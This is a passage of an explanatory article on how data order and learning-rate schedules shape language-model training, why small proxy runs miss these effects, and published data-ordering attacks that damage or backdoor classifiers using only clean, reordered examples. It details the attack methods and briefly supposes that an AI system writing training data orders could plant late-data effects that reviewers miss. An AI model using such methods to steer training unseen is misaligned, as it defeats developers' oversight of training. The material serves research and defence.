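# Data order and learning-rate schedule effects that small proxy training runs miss

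## Training order, learning-rate schedules and proxy runs

A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The model processes text in small portions, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have predicted that portion a little better. Recent training runs repeat this over more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

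Developers choose the training text, the order in which the model sees it, and how large an update each portion produces. The order and the update sizes affect the finished model even if the text stays the same. When two runs use the same data and differ only in when the model sees each part, any difference between the trained models is an order effect.

Trying many data orders on the full run, which produces the model people will use, would take too much compute. Developers instead try them on a proxy run, which is shorter, uses a smaller model, or both. This is usually sensible, but it can fail when the proxy run weights early and late data differently from the full run.

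### One step of gradient descent

The basic method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of training examples, which in a large language-model run may hold a few million tokens, and computes the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts them. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

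θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · g(t)

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, g(t) for the gradient and η(t) for the learning rate, which scales the step. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning rate as an "implicit importance weight" on each sample. In the paper's main setup, the learning rate falls from 0.003 to 0.00001, so a batch at the end moves the parameters 1/300 as far as a batch with an equally large gradient at the peak learning rate.

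Each gradient is computed from the current batch alone, so a later step can undo some of the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0. Batch A pulls w towards 1, batch B pulls it towards 0, and each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. With η at 0.5 for both steps, A then B leaves w at 0.25, while B then A leaves it at 0.5, so A has more influence when it comes last. If η drops to 0.1 for the second step, the same two batches leave w at 0.45 for A then B and at 0.1 for B then A, so A has more influence when it comes first.

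In catastrophic forgetting, later training undoes what a language model learned earlier. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) examines this in fine-tuning, where a finished model trains further on new data. Without a countermeasure, fine-tuning makes the model's predictions on old data substantially worse. Mixing old data back in, known as replay, greatly reduces the damage but cannot remove all of it if the model lacks the capacity to hold both.

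### Learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule sets the learning rate η at each step of a training run. Most schedules start with a short warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, and differ in how the rate changes afterward.

- A constant schedule stays at the peak until training stops.
- A cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave down to a floor, commonly 10% of the peak. If η₀ is the peak, α the ratio of floor to peak and T the number of steps, the rate at step t is η₀ · [(1+α)/2 + (1−α)/2 · cos(πt/T)].
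- Linear decay to zero follows a straight line from the peak to nothing at the last step.
- Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the peak for most of the run and brings the rate down only in a final stretch.

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit of lowering the learning rate by dividing training into two phases. Early on, the model has to move away from its random starting values, and large steps do that quickly. Later, the main obstacle is noise, because each batch is a small sample and its gradient points partly in an accidental direction. Small steps average out this noise. They compared schedules on models of 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and linear decay to zero gave the lowest loss at the usual ratio of data to model size, provided each schedule used its own best peak rate. One 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with linear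 decay to zero on 80 tokens per parameter than with linear decay to 10% of the peak on 200 tokens per parameter.

Annealing is the last part of a training run, when the learning rate falls towards zero, and much of the visible improvement happens then. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, held the rate constant and then lowered it over the last 20% of steps. The loss dropped sharply as soon as the decay began and ended level with that of a well-tuned cosine run. They also confirmed an older finding that a model trained on a cosine schedule does best at a given step only if the schedule ends at that step, so a checkpoint from partway through a longer schedule performs worse than a model could after the same amount of training.

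That drawback is one reason WSD is popular. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, chose it for a family of Japanese models because the final token budget might change during the project. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they forked the run, decayed the learning rate on the fork and let the main run continue at the peak rate. They did this for their 8-billion-parameter model at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and each time the benchmark scores climbed rapidly once the decay started. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, used WSD for a 20-trillion-token run and spread the decay over the last 5 trillion. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the decay takes up the last 30% of steps.

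### Mid-training and curricula

A data schedule sets which data the model sees when, and in what proportions. The neutral choice is to shuffle everything, while a curriculum deliberately sorts or stages the data, for instance from low quality to high. Sorting sample by sample is mostly a research topic, but staging is ordinary practice. A model first trains on broad web text and then, in mid-training, on a smaller curated mix with more mathematics, code and question-answer material. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Here it means a late phase of pretraining.

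The ratio of annealing tokens to general tokens varies a great deal. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists MiniCPM with 20 billion annealing tokens after 1 trillion general ones, and Nemotron-4 with 1 trillion after 8 trillion. The OLMo 2 team ran mid-training several times with the data in different random orders and averaged the resulting models, which treats the order within that phase as noise.

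Developers put high-quality data late in training partly to limit forgetting, since less training remains to overwrite it. However, the learning rate also falls late in training. NVIDIA switched from its diverse mix to its high-quality mix at about 15 trillion tokens, just where the decay began. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes a second stage that trains on 1.4 trillion curated tokens while the learning rate falls. Late data has more influence because it is recent but less because the steps are shrinking, and the schedule determines which effect is larger. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports experiments in which switching only the learning-rate schedule changed which data schedule performed best, much as in the one-parameter example.

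### Three ways to shrink a run

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Developers use small runs particularly to make decisions about data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that data teams at leading companies routinely train a small model on each candidate dataset, with identical settings, and recommend the dataset that scores best. The LLM-jp-4 team compared 13 data mixtures in runs of 400 billion tokens before committing to about 10.5 trillion, some 26 times as many.

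A developer can shrink a training run by using a smaller model, stopping early, or compressing the whole plan into fewer steps. Developers often combine these methods, but each distorts different aspects of training.

A smaller model can go through the whole schedule, so the relative weight of early and late data can stay as planned, but the best learning rate may change. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best rate shifted with the width of the network when its layers were set up in the standard way, and the value from a small proxy did not carry over. Scaling rules can correct for this. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) used such rules in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* to tune a 50-million-parameter model, and the settings still helped in runs with several hundred times the compute. Even with these rules, a small model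 and a large one may not learn the same things from the same late data.

A truncated proxy follows the full run's schedule from the beginning and stops early, so it never reaches the decay. A rescaled proxy fits the whole schedule, including the decay, into fewer steps. Two sets of 2,000-step runs in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) show that the final learning rates can differ by a factor of 98. Some of the smaller models used a 2,000-step cosine schedule, which took the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.000003. The 8-billion-parameter models followed a 20,000-step cosine schedule and stopped at step 2,000, when the learning rate was still at 98% of its peak.

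Stopping a proxy run early can also give the wrong sign for an effect, even when the data order doesn't change. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44% of training and then switched it off. At the switch, the model's loss was 0.26 nats (the unit of loss) worse than that of a twin trained without weight decay. It caught up only after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 nats ahead. Anyone who judged the plan from a proxy run stopped halfway would have rejected it. The researchers had chosen the plan using a 162-million-parameter proxy that trained through its own complete schedule, so in this case using a smaller model was a safe way to save compute, though stopping early would not have been.

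Rescaling also causes a problem, because the best learning rate depends on the run's length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best peak rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, so a proxy a tenth as long as the full run does best with a peak about three times as high. A tester has to either keep the full run's peak, which is too low for the proxy, or retune it and test a different schedule. In a separate search, the same researchers compared 4,842 step-shaped schedules to find the best one at each of five run lengths. The best short schedule was never the opening part of the best longer one, which suggests that truncating a well-tuned long run produces a badly tuned proxy.

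Some developers skip the decay and average several checkpoints instead, as in *Let's Scale Step by Step*. Averaging removes much of the noise that annealing would remove, though Hägele and colleagues found that it did not quite match a real decay. Late batches still get full-sized steps, so even if the averaged model scores close to an annealed one, the balance between early and late data remains that of a constant schedule.

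### A worked example

The sum of the learning rate over a stretch of steps roughly measures how much that stretch can move the model. If the full run uses linear decay to zero, and we ignore warmup, the graph of the schedule is a triangle. The last fraction f of the steps forms a smaller triangle of the same shape with f² of the area, so the last 10% of steps get 1% of the summed learning rate.

Suppose a tester shrinks the run to a tenth of its length and compresses the data order to match, so that data from the last 10% of the full run falls in the last 10% of the proxy. If the schedule is rescaled to the proxy's length, it keeps its triangular shape and the last tenth again gets 1% of the summed learning rate. If the schedule is truncated, the rate falls only from 100% to 90% of the peak before training stops. It averages 95% of the peak over the whole proxy and 90.5% over the last tenth,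 so that tenth gets 0.1 × 90.5/95, or about 9.5%.

| Run | Share of its first 10% of steps | Share of its last 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | 19% | 1% |
| Rescaled proxy, a tenth as long | 19% | 1% |
| Truncated proxy, stopped at a tenth | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Late data's share of the summed learning rate is thus more than nine times as large in the truncated proxy as in the full run, and early data's share is about half as large. If the tester follows the original data order and stops early, the late data never appears. The gap is narrower for schedules that decay late. By the same calculation, assuming a constant batch size, the high-quality data in the last quarter of NVIDIA's run gets about 10% of the summed learning rate.

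Even with equal shares, the rescaled proxy differs from the full run in its total summed learning rate, which is only a tenth as large when the peak is the same. An effect that needs the weights to move a certain amount may therefore not have time to develop in the proxy.

The example also leaves out how the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, handles older updates. Most large runs use AdamW, which includes weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues show that the final parameters are in effect a weighted average of all past updates, in which each step shrinks the weight of earlier updates. With the LLM-jp-4 team's peak rate and weight decay, the average reaches back roughly 33,000 steps. That is about 1% of the 3 million steps in the first phase of their 8-billion-parameter run, but it would be 17% of a 400-billion-token run with the same settings and batch size. Even this description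 leaves out the effect of early training on later updates. The sum also ignores forgetting, since it gives a batch the same share whether later batches reinforce or contradict what the model learned from it.

AI systems that already write training code could also write both the data order and the learning-rate schedule. A reviewer who tests such a plan on a proxy run could miss the effect of the late documents, because the proxy may weight them differently from the full run or stop before it reaches them. Reading the documents individually may not reveal that effect either, since each one may look ordinary.

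## Reordering clean data to damage or backdoor an image classifier

The first well-known attacks through data order came from computer security researchers working with small image classifiers. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks in which the attacker controls only which training examples the model sees and when, without changing any example or label. Some of the resulting classifiers did little better than guessing. Others worked normally until a certain pattern appeared in an image, and then tended to give an answer the attacker had chosen. This kind of triggered behaviour is called a backdoor, and researchers had commonly believed that planting one required tampering with the data.

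Most later work on the subject starts from this paper. Its results partly hold up, though one of its headline numbers probably has little to do with data order.

### What the attacker controls

Image classifiers usually train for many epochs, or full passes over the same dataset. Before each epoch, software shuffles the examples and splits them into batches. Shumailov and colleagues place their attacker at this step. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the storage system, the random sampler or the code that loads batches in advance. In a large project, different organisations may run these components, and developers rarely check that the order is random.

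The attacker has three options:

- Reordering keeps each batch intact and changes the sequence of batches.
- Reshuffling moves individual examples between batches, but each example still appears once per epoch.
- Replacing lets some examples repeat and others drop out.

Reordering and reshuffling produce order effects in the strict sense. Replacing, which all the backdoors rely on, does not quite do so, because the model no longer trains on every example equally often.

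To choose an order, the attacker needs to know how well the model does on each example. An attacker with access to the model can compute its losses directly. One without access trains a weaker surrogate model on the same batches and uses its losses instead. During the first epoch, this attacker passes the data through unchanged and records it. From the second epoch on, the attacker ranks the recorded data by the surrogate's current loss and feeds it to the target model in a chosen pattern, such as lowest or highest loss first. The ranking changes as training continues, so the attack adapts to the run.

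### Where order enters the mathematics

Suppose the learning rate η stays fixed and training starts at parameters θ₁. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of batches 1 and 2 at that starting point. The first step gives

θ₂ = θ₁ − η g₁

The second step uses batch 2's gradient at θ₂, which differs slightly from g₂ because the parameters have moved. To a first approximation, the difference is the move multiplied by H₂, the Hessian of batch 2's loss. This is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The gradient at θ₂ is therefore about g₂ − η H₂ g₁, and after two steps

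θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η (g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂ g₁

If the batches swap places, the sum g₁ + g₂ stays the same, but the last term becomes η² H₁ g₂. Over N steps, each batch picks up one such correction from every batch before it:

θ(N+1) = θ₁ − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Hⱼ gₖ + terms of order N³η³

The second sum runs over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j. The term in η is the same for every batch order, so batch order first affects the result in the η² term.

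In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the two data orders leave w at 0.25 and 0.5 when η is 0.5 for both steps. When η is 0.1 for both steps, they leave w at 0.09 and 0.10. The gap is η² in both cases, so a learning rate five times smaller makes the order effect 25 times smaller, and a proxy run at a tiny learning rate would miss nearly all of it.

Shumailov and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they fitted a straight line to noisy points. When they sorted the points by error and trained on one at a time, the line's two parameters swung around their correct values without settling. A learning rate ten times larger made the swings much bigger. Training on batches of four points reduced the swings enough for the fit to converge.

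The derivation and the paper's analysis both assume a fixed learning rate. Under a decaying schedule, the term in η becomes a sum of ηⱼ gⱼ, with each gradient multiplied by the learning rate at its step. That sum depends on order, and it is the main source of the gap between the two orders in the one-parameter model when η drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Someone who controls both the data order and the schedule can therefore influence training more than the attacker in these experiments, whose reordering acted only through the corrections.

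The expansion is a poor guide to the size of the effect over a whole epoch. With batches of 32, one epoch of the paper's main image dataset takes about 1,560 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the product Nη is about 156, and the terms the expansion neglects are far from negligible. The attack also doesn't compute the second-order term, because that would take too much computation. Instead, it sorts by loss, assuming that examples with a large loss also have a large gradient. Shumailov and colleagues concede that this assumption may not hold for every model and justify it by the computation it saves.

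### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and AGNews (news items sorted by topic). The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, and a simple text classifier that averages word vectors. Each range in the table below covers four ways of sorting by loss, all with batches of 32.

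| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Recorded batches, reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Fresh batches each epoch, reordered | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Recorded examples, reshuffled | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Fresh examples each epoch, reshuffled | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

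Reordering recorded batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on CIFAR-100, with little or no effect on AGNews. When the attacker drew the data afresh every epoch and then reordered the batches, the drop on CIFAR-10 was only about one point or less. Accuracy on the image datasets already varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the larger CIFAR-10 drop is not strong evidence that the sequence of batches matters.

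Besides changing the order, resampling puts different examples together in each batch and renews the random crops and rotations, so the model rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. An attacker who records the first epoch and replays it freezes both the batches and the crops and rotations. Under replay, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell, as one would expect if the network memorised a fixed set of pictures. The AGNews classifier used no crops or rotations, and its accuracy barely changed. The paper's results don't include a control that replays the same frozen batches in random order. From the table, I think freezing caused most of the damage, but without that control it is uncertain how much came from freezing and how much from the order.

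Reshuffling individual examples did far more harm than reordering whole batches, and on CIFAR-10 the harm persisted after resampling. Shumailov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much gradients vary. An attack that sorts by loss needs items that differ strongly from one another. Averaging over many examples makes randomly filled batches similar, while individual examples keep their full variation. Language-model batches average over millions of tokens, so by this argument reordering whole batches should have even less effect.

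A reshuffling attack would be easy to notice, though. The target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked in the first epoch, while the attacker was still recording, and then stayed close to random guessing for almost all of the remaining training.

A less noticeable version of the attack changes the data order in only one epoch. Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on randomly ordered data except in the tenth epoch, when they ordered the batches from lowest to highest loss. At epoch 100 the network was still about 3% less accurate than with random order throughout. That difference is at the edge of the normal variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that one badly ordered epoch does lasting damage. Filling each batch with pictures of a single class did more damage, and the network took more than 90 epochs to recover.

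### Backdoors from untampered pictures

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a coloured patch, to some training pictures and labelling them all with the class they want. The model learns to connect the patch with that label. Shumailov and colleagues got a similar result without showing the model any picture that contained the trigger.

This is possible because a training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch. Two batches of different pictures move the parameters in nearly the same way if their average gradients nearly match. An attacker can work out how tampered pictures would change the model, then choose ordinary pictures that change it in roughly the same way. A rough match is easier to find in a large dataset because there are so many possible batches.

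Clean examples usually can't match the backdoor gradient exactly. The paper's mathematical argument requires the gradients of natural examples to vary in every direction. If the second component of every natural gradient were twice the first, no mixture of them could produce a gradient with two equal components. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so their gradients span at most 50,000 directions, while VGG16, the network under attack, has millions of parameters. The attack still works because the network learns the backdoor from approximate matches over several batches.

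The networks had ten epochs of mostly ordinary training before they received the attacker's batches. The trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole picture. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures with the trigger that the network put in the attacker's class. Chance is about 10%, and the ± figures are standard deviations across target classes.

| Batch size | Tampered pictures | Clean pictures, model access | Clean pictures, surrogate only |
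|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7% | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 56.3% ± 19.6 |
| 64 | 99.6% | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 48.8% ± 23.3 |
| 128 | 99.7% | 69.5% ± 20.7 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |

The paper's introduction gives backdoor success rates of 91% with model access and 68% without, against 99% for tampered pictures. These are the best results in each column, and they come from different batch sizes. Accuracy on pictures without the trigger stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as in normally trained networks, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

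The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With a pattern of nine white lines, it was 22% to 34% when the attacker had access to the model and 16% to 18% otherwise. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the attacker mainly controls the network's outputs on images far from anything in its training data, where it would have made a mistake anyway.

They also backdoored a text classifier, with a string of 50 commas as the trigger. At a batch size of 32, the success rate was 69% with access to the model and 58% without it, compared with 16% for a clean model. At a batch size of 128, the rates with and without access fell to 5% and 3%.

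These backdoors are weaker evidence about order than the paper's title implies. Replacing examples changes which gradients enter the first-order sum, so the attacker need not rely on the small η² corrections. An auditor who counted how often each example appeared could in principle notice the repeats. The attacker's batches also came last, so no later training could overwrite them. In a run whose learning rate anneals to zero, they would come when the steps were smallest.

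### What the surrogate models reveal

The surrogates were much weaker than their targets and could not learn the datasets as well. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, guided the data order for ResNet-18, and MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, guided it for ResNet-50. Reshuffling guided by a surrogate still damaged ResNet-18 about as badly as reshuffling guided by ResNet-18's own losses.

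This suggests that we can learn something about large models from small ones. At least on these datasets, many of the same examples were hard for a weak network and a stronger one at the same point in training. Backdoors transferred less well. At a batch size of 32, the success rate was 91% with access to the target model and 56% without it, probably because imitating a gradient takes more precise information than ranking examples by difficulty.

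Ranking examples with a surrogate is also easier than forecasting with a proxy run. The surrogate trains alongside the target on the same batches, and the attacker uses it only to rank examples for the next stretch of training. A proxy run is used to predict the final result of a later run, which often follows a different schedule.

### Later attacks and limits

*Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) derives how fast training converges when an adversary picks the shuffle, and its analysis supports the finding that such reshuffling slows training and lowers accuracy. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers the harder goal of steering a model to one exact set of parameters by reordering its original data. Its analysis suggests that this is unlikely to succeed, though reordering can much more easily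 push a model in a general direction.

The newest attack, from *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has a modest effect. The attacker places 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits ahead of the rest, picking images that would push some of the network's units towards permanently outputting zero. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for the normal order. Each figure comes from one run, and the attacker had full access to the model.

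Fairness research gives clearer evidence that data order can change a model without lowering its overall accuracy. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as predicting income and measured the gap in error rates between men and women. Across 50 runs with the same data order but different starting parameters, the gaps rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs had the same starting parameters but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04.

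The most recent batches had most of the influence on fairness scores. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints with different training histories and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. Within about an epoch, the checkpoints' fairness scores had converged. The researchers then built an epoch that ended with a chosen mix of examples and moved the leftover examples to the front, so the data stayed the same. One such epoch shifted accuracy from one group to another, with little change in overall accuracy except at extreme mixes. An adversarial version widened the gap between men and women even when training included standard corrections for bias.

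This fits poorly with an example that Shumailov and his co-authors gave in a 2021 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog. They imagined a lender who starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women from a representative dataset, counting on that early bias to shape the model. In the networks that Ganesh and colleagues tested, later batches would probably have removed the bias, and a dishonest lender would have done better to put the skewed examples last. But those networks had already converged, and early data may matter more while a model is still forming its basic features.

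*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports a much larger effect of order in a two-layer transformer. The model was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, using 0.3% of all possible pairs. With a fresh shuffle every epoch, it scored 0.30% on new pairs after 5,000 epochs. It reached 99.5% by epoch 659 with one random order repeated every epoch, and by epoch 487 with a specially sorted order. When the pairs were sorted by their answer, it did not learn at all.

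LeDoux explains the effect with the same second-order term, extended to AdamW. Fresh shuffles make the corrections point in different directions, so they mostly cancel, while a repeated order applies similar corrections every epoch, so they build up. The task suits this effect because remainders repeat in a cycle and almost any fixed order contains a pattern the model can use. On an easier version with a much smaller divisor, where the training set covered 26.5% of all possible pairs, a fixed order sped up learning by only about 20%. LeDoux leaves open whether anyone could control the effect in a large model that learns many things at once.

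LeDoux also raises a possibility that involves no attacker. If one model arranges the training data for another and is rewarded for the second model's performance, it may drift towards orders that shape the second model in ways nobody checks. LeDoux did not test this, but proposes having an independent process randomise the order.

Other defences focus on the source of randomness. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) hid an attack in a random number generator, and the standard statistical tests failed to detect it. The attack falsified a measure of a model's robustness and did not involve data order. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) list data ordering among the attacks that bad randomness makes possible, and built a tool that replaces insecure random functions in PyTorch. Such a tool can protect a shuffle,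 but it does not help when developers choose the order on purpose, as they do in a curriculum or in mid-training.

### No test on single-pass language-model training

No published experiment appears to test an order-only attack on a language model that sees its training data once. The closest tests, such as those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), vary the position of tampered examples during fine-tuning.

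Several features of the image experiments would not carry over to language-model training. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker without model access recorded the data during the first epoch and reordered it afterward, but a single-pass run has no second epoch. LeDoux's effect depends on repeating the same order hundreds of times. The CIFAR-10 runs also used a high learning rate, 0.1 with Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. The learning rate for Luo and colleagues' language models peaked at 0.003.

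Other differences would help an attacker. An attacker who plans a language-model run can have the whole dataset before training starts, so doesn't need to record it first. A larger dataset also offers more ordinary examples for imitating a chosen gradient. But this attacker would have to fix the order in advance, without the feedback during training that guided the attacks on image classifiers.

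## High-quality data placed late: how learning-rate decay reverses the result

Saving the best data for the end of training limits forgetting, but the learning rate has usually decayed by then, so the model takes its smallest steps on that data. Two linked sets of experiments on language models measured how these effects combine, and in both, changing only the learning-rate schedule changed which data order worked best.

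### Sorting 30 billion tokens by quality

Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. A small classifier scored each document by its resemblance to material known to be good, such as instruction data and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations. The researchers trained each model on the documents in random order, in order from lowest score to highest, or in order from highest to lowest. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

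| Schedule | Shuffled | Low to high | High to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| WSD | 50.56 | 50.34 | not reported |

At a constant learning rate, sorting the data from low to high quality raised scores by 1.57 points over shuffling. The gain shrank to 0.60 points under a cosine schedule, and under WSD, sorting scored 0.22 points lower than shuffling. Decay also reduced the harm from the reverse order, which lowered scores by 2.0 points at a constant rate and 1.5 under cosine.

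The researchers also tracked the loss on 100,000 held-out documents with the highest quality scores. Sorting from low to high quality gave a clearly lower loss at a constant learning rate, but decay removed most of that advantage. This test somewhat favours sorting, because the sorted run ends on documents much like those in the test. The benchmarks are a more independent check, and they show the same decline. Cosine decay hurt sorting more than WSD did on the held-out documents, but not on the benchmarks. The deficit of 0.22 points under WSD is too small to show that sorting does harm, so it is safer to conclude that its advantage disappeared.

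To test whether decay was responsible, Luo and colleagues varied its length from 0% to 37% of training and, separately, the final learning rate. Longer decay and a lower final learning rate each shrank the sorted data's lead.

Removing the decay isn't enough to solve the problem. The sorted run at a constant learning rate scored 49.37, below the 50.56 that shuffled data reached under WSD.

### Why decay cancels the benefit

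Each gradient contains a signal, the direction that would help on average, and noise. Learning-rate decay is meant to reduce the effect of the noise, but it also reduces the effect of the signal. This is worthwhile late in training when the data is shuffled, because the signal is no better than it was earlier. But when the data is sorted so that the highest-quality examples come last, the final batches have the best signal of the run, and decay reduces how much the model learns from them.

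Luo and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a two-parameter model. The model starts at distance L from its target, (0, 0), along a signal axis. The M training points are evenly spaced between the start and the target on this axis, with better data closer to the target. On the other axis, each point has a random value between −L and L. Shuffled training moves the model towards the average point, about L/2 from the target, and no learning-rate schedule can prevent this. Training from worst to best moves the model towards the target.

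Suppose the learning rate stays at 1/2 until the last T₀ steps and then falls through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With this decay, the final parameters are almost exactly a plain average of the last T₀ points. Averaging removes noise, but it also leaves the model behind the newest and best data. Ignoring constant factors, the expected final loss is

L² · [(T₀/M)² + 1/T₀]

The first term is the lag and the second is the remaining noise. If decay always takes up 10% of the run, the lag term stays at 0.01 however long the run is. The best T₀ grows only as M^(2/3), so the best share of the run for decay falls as the run gets longer. By this formula, the best share is about 8% for 1,000 steps and 0.8% for a million. A developer who tuned the share on the short run and kept it for the long one would get a loss more than 30 times the lowest achievable.

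Real models are unlikely to be that sensitive, because the example assumes that low-quality data pulls the model towards the wrong place, which strongly favours sorting. But the example shows that a rescaled proxy can have the right shape and still give the wrong answer.

### Milder decay and checkpoint averaging

One remedy is to decay the learning rate less. The best final learning rate was close to zero for shuffled data but about a third of the peak for sorted data, and the sorted run with that setting beat the best shuffled run.

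The other remedy is to keep the learning rate constant and average the last six checkpoints. Averaging raised the sorted run from 49.37 to 50.95, above the 50.56 for shuffled data under WSD. It also raised the shuffled run from 47.80 to 49.94, which is still below the WSD result.

Comparing two sets of averaging weights provides a small check on the explanation. One set imitates learning-rate decay by giving 42% of the weight to the oldest of the six checkpoints and 5% to the newest. On sorted data it scored 50.68, compared with 50.94 for equal weights. If the explanation is right, the score should be lower, because imitating decay again reduces the influence of the latest data.

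Luo and colleagues report that combining milder decay with averaging gave the largest improvement, 1.64 points over standard decay on the same data in shuffled order.

Luo and colleagues also imitated mid-training with 29 billion tokens of less filtered text followed by 5 billion tokens of better text. Sorting both phases from worst to best and averaging checkpoints at a constant learning rate gained 1.20 points. Sorting only the better text gained nothing, which is surprising if the benefit comes entirely from giving the best documents larger steps. They suggest that putting the worst documents first also lets the model forget them.

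The gain also depends on the quality score. When the researchers sorted the documents by a different score, their best run averaged 49.51, below the 50.56 for shuffled data under WSD in the main experiment.

### Folding at low and high learning rates

Earlier researchers had also found that simple sorting helped little, and some tried more elaborate orders. In *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed folding, which takes documents ranked from worst to best and deals them into piles like cards. With three piles, the model first sees the documents ranked 1, 4, 7 and so on, then 2, 5, 8, then 3, 6, 9. Each pile also runs from worst to best, so the model sees good documents at three points in training instead of only at the end.

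In a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens, folding raised the average benchmark score from 36.37 to 38.08. Models with 470 million and 1 billion parameters gained almost as much. For the smallest model, the gain shrank with more training data, from 1.71 points at 1 billion tokens to 1.38 at 10 billion and 0.83 at 50 billion. A forecast based on the shortest run would therefore have overestimated the gain in the longest run by about a factor of two.

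Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models with various curricula. The clearest benefit was faster progress in the early and middle parts of training. In a truncated proxy run, that would tend to look like a better final model. They also tested an interleaved order, similar to folding, on 10 billion tokens. It helped consistently when they ranked documents by length or compressibility, but helped little or not at all with the other difficulty measures.

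Luo and colleagues tried three-pile folding on a 500-million-parameter model at two peak learning rates:

| Peak learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 38.75 | 38.99 | 39.22 |
| 0.003 | 45.13 | 45.20 | 44.77 |

Folding ranked first of the three orders at the low learning rate and last at the high one. Both results use the same model size, so size can't explain the reversal. All three orders also scored about six points lower at the low rate, so a test of folding at that rate would have used a badly tuned run.

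In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, folding beat plain sorting on the held-out documents under a cosine schedule but lost to shuffling, and at a constant rate plain sorting won. Luo and colleagues think folding mostly compensates for a poor learning-rate schedule by moving some good data to a point in training when steps are larger. Their results fit that explanation, but the differences in the table are under half a point and Dai and colleagues used a different quality score, so folding may still help in other settings.

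Other effects of data order can also depend on model size. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three linguistic curricula in Pythia, a family of open models. Random order produced noisier gradients than the curricula in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed in the larger ones. A small proxy would therefore exaggerate this effect, which concerns training stability and not the finished model's accuracy.

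### Moving a fixed amount of maths data

Sorting changes the position of every document. Mid-training raises the narrower question of when to add a limited supply of curated data to a run that otherwise uses web text.

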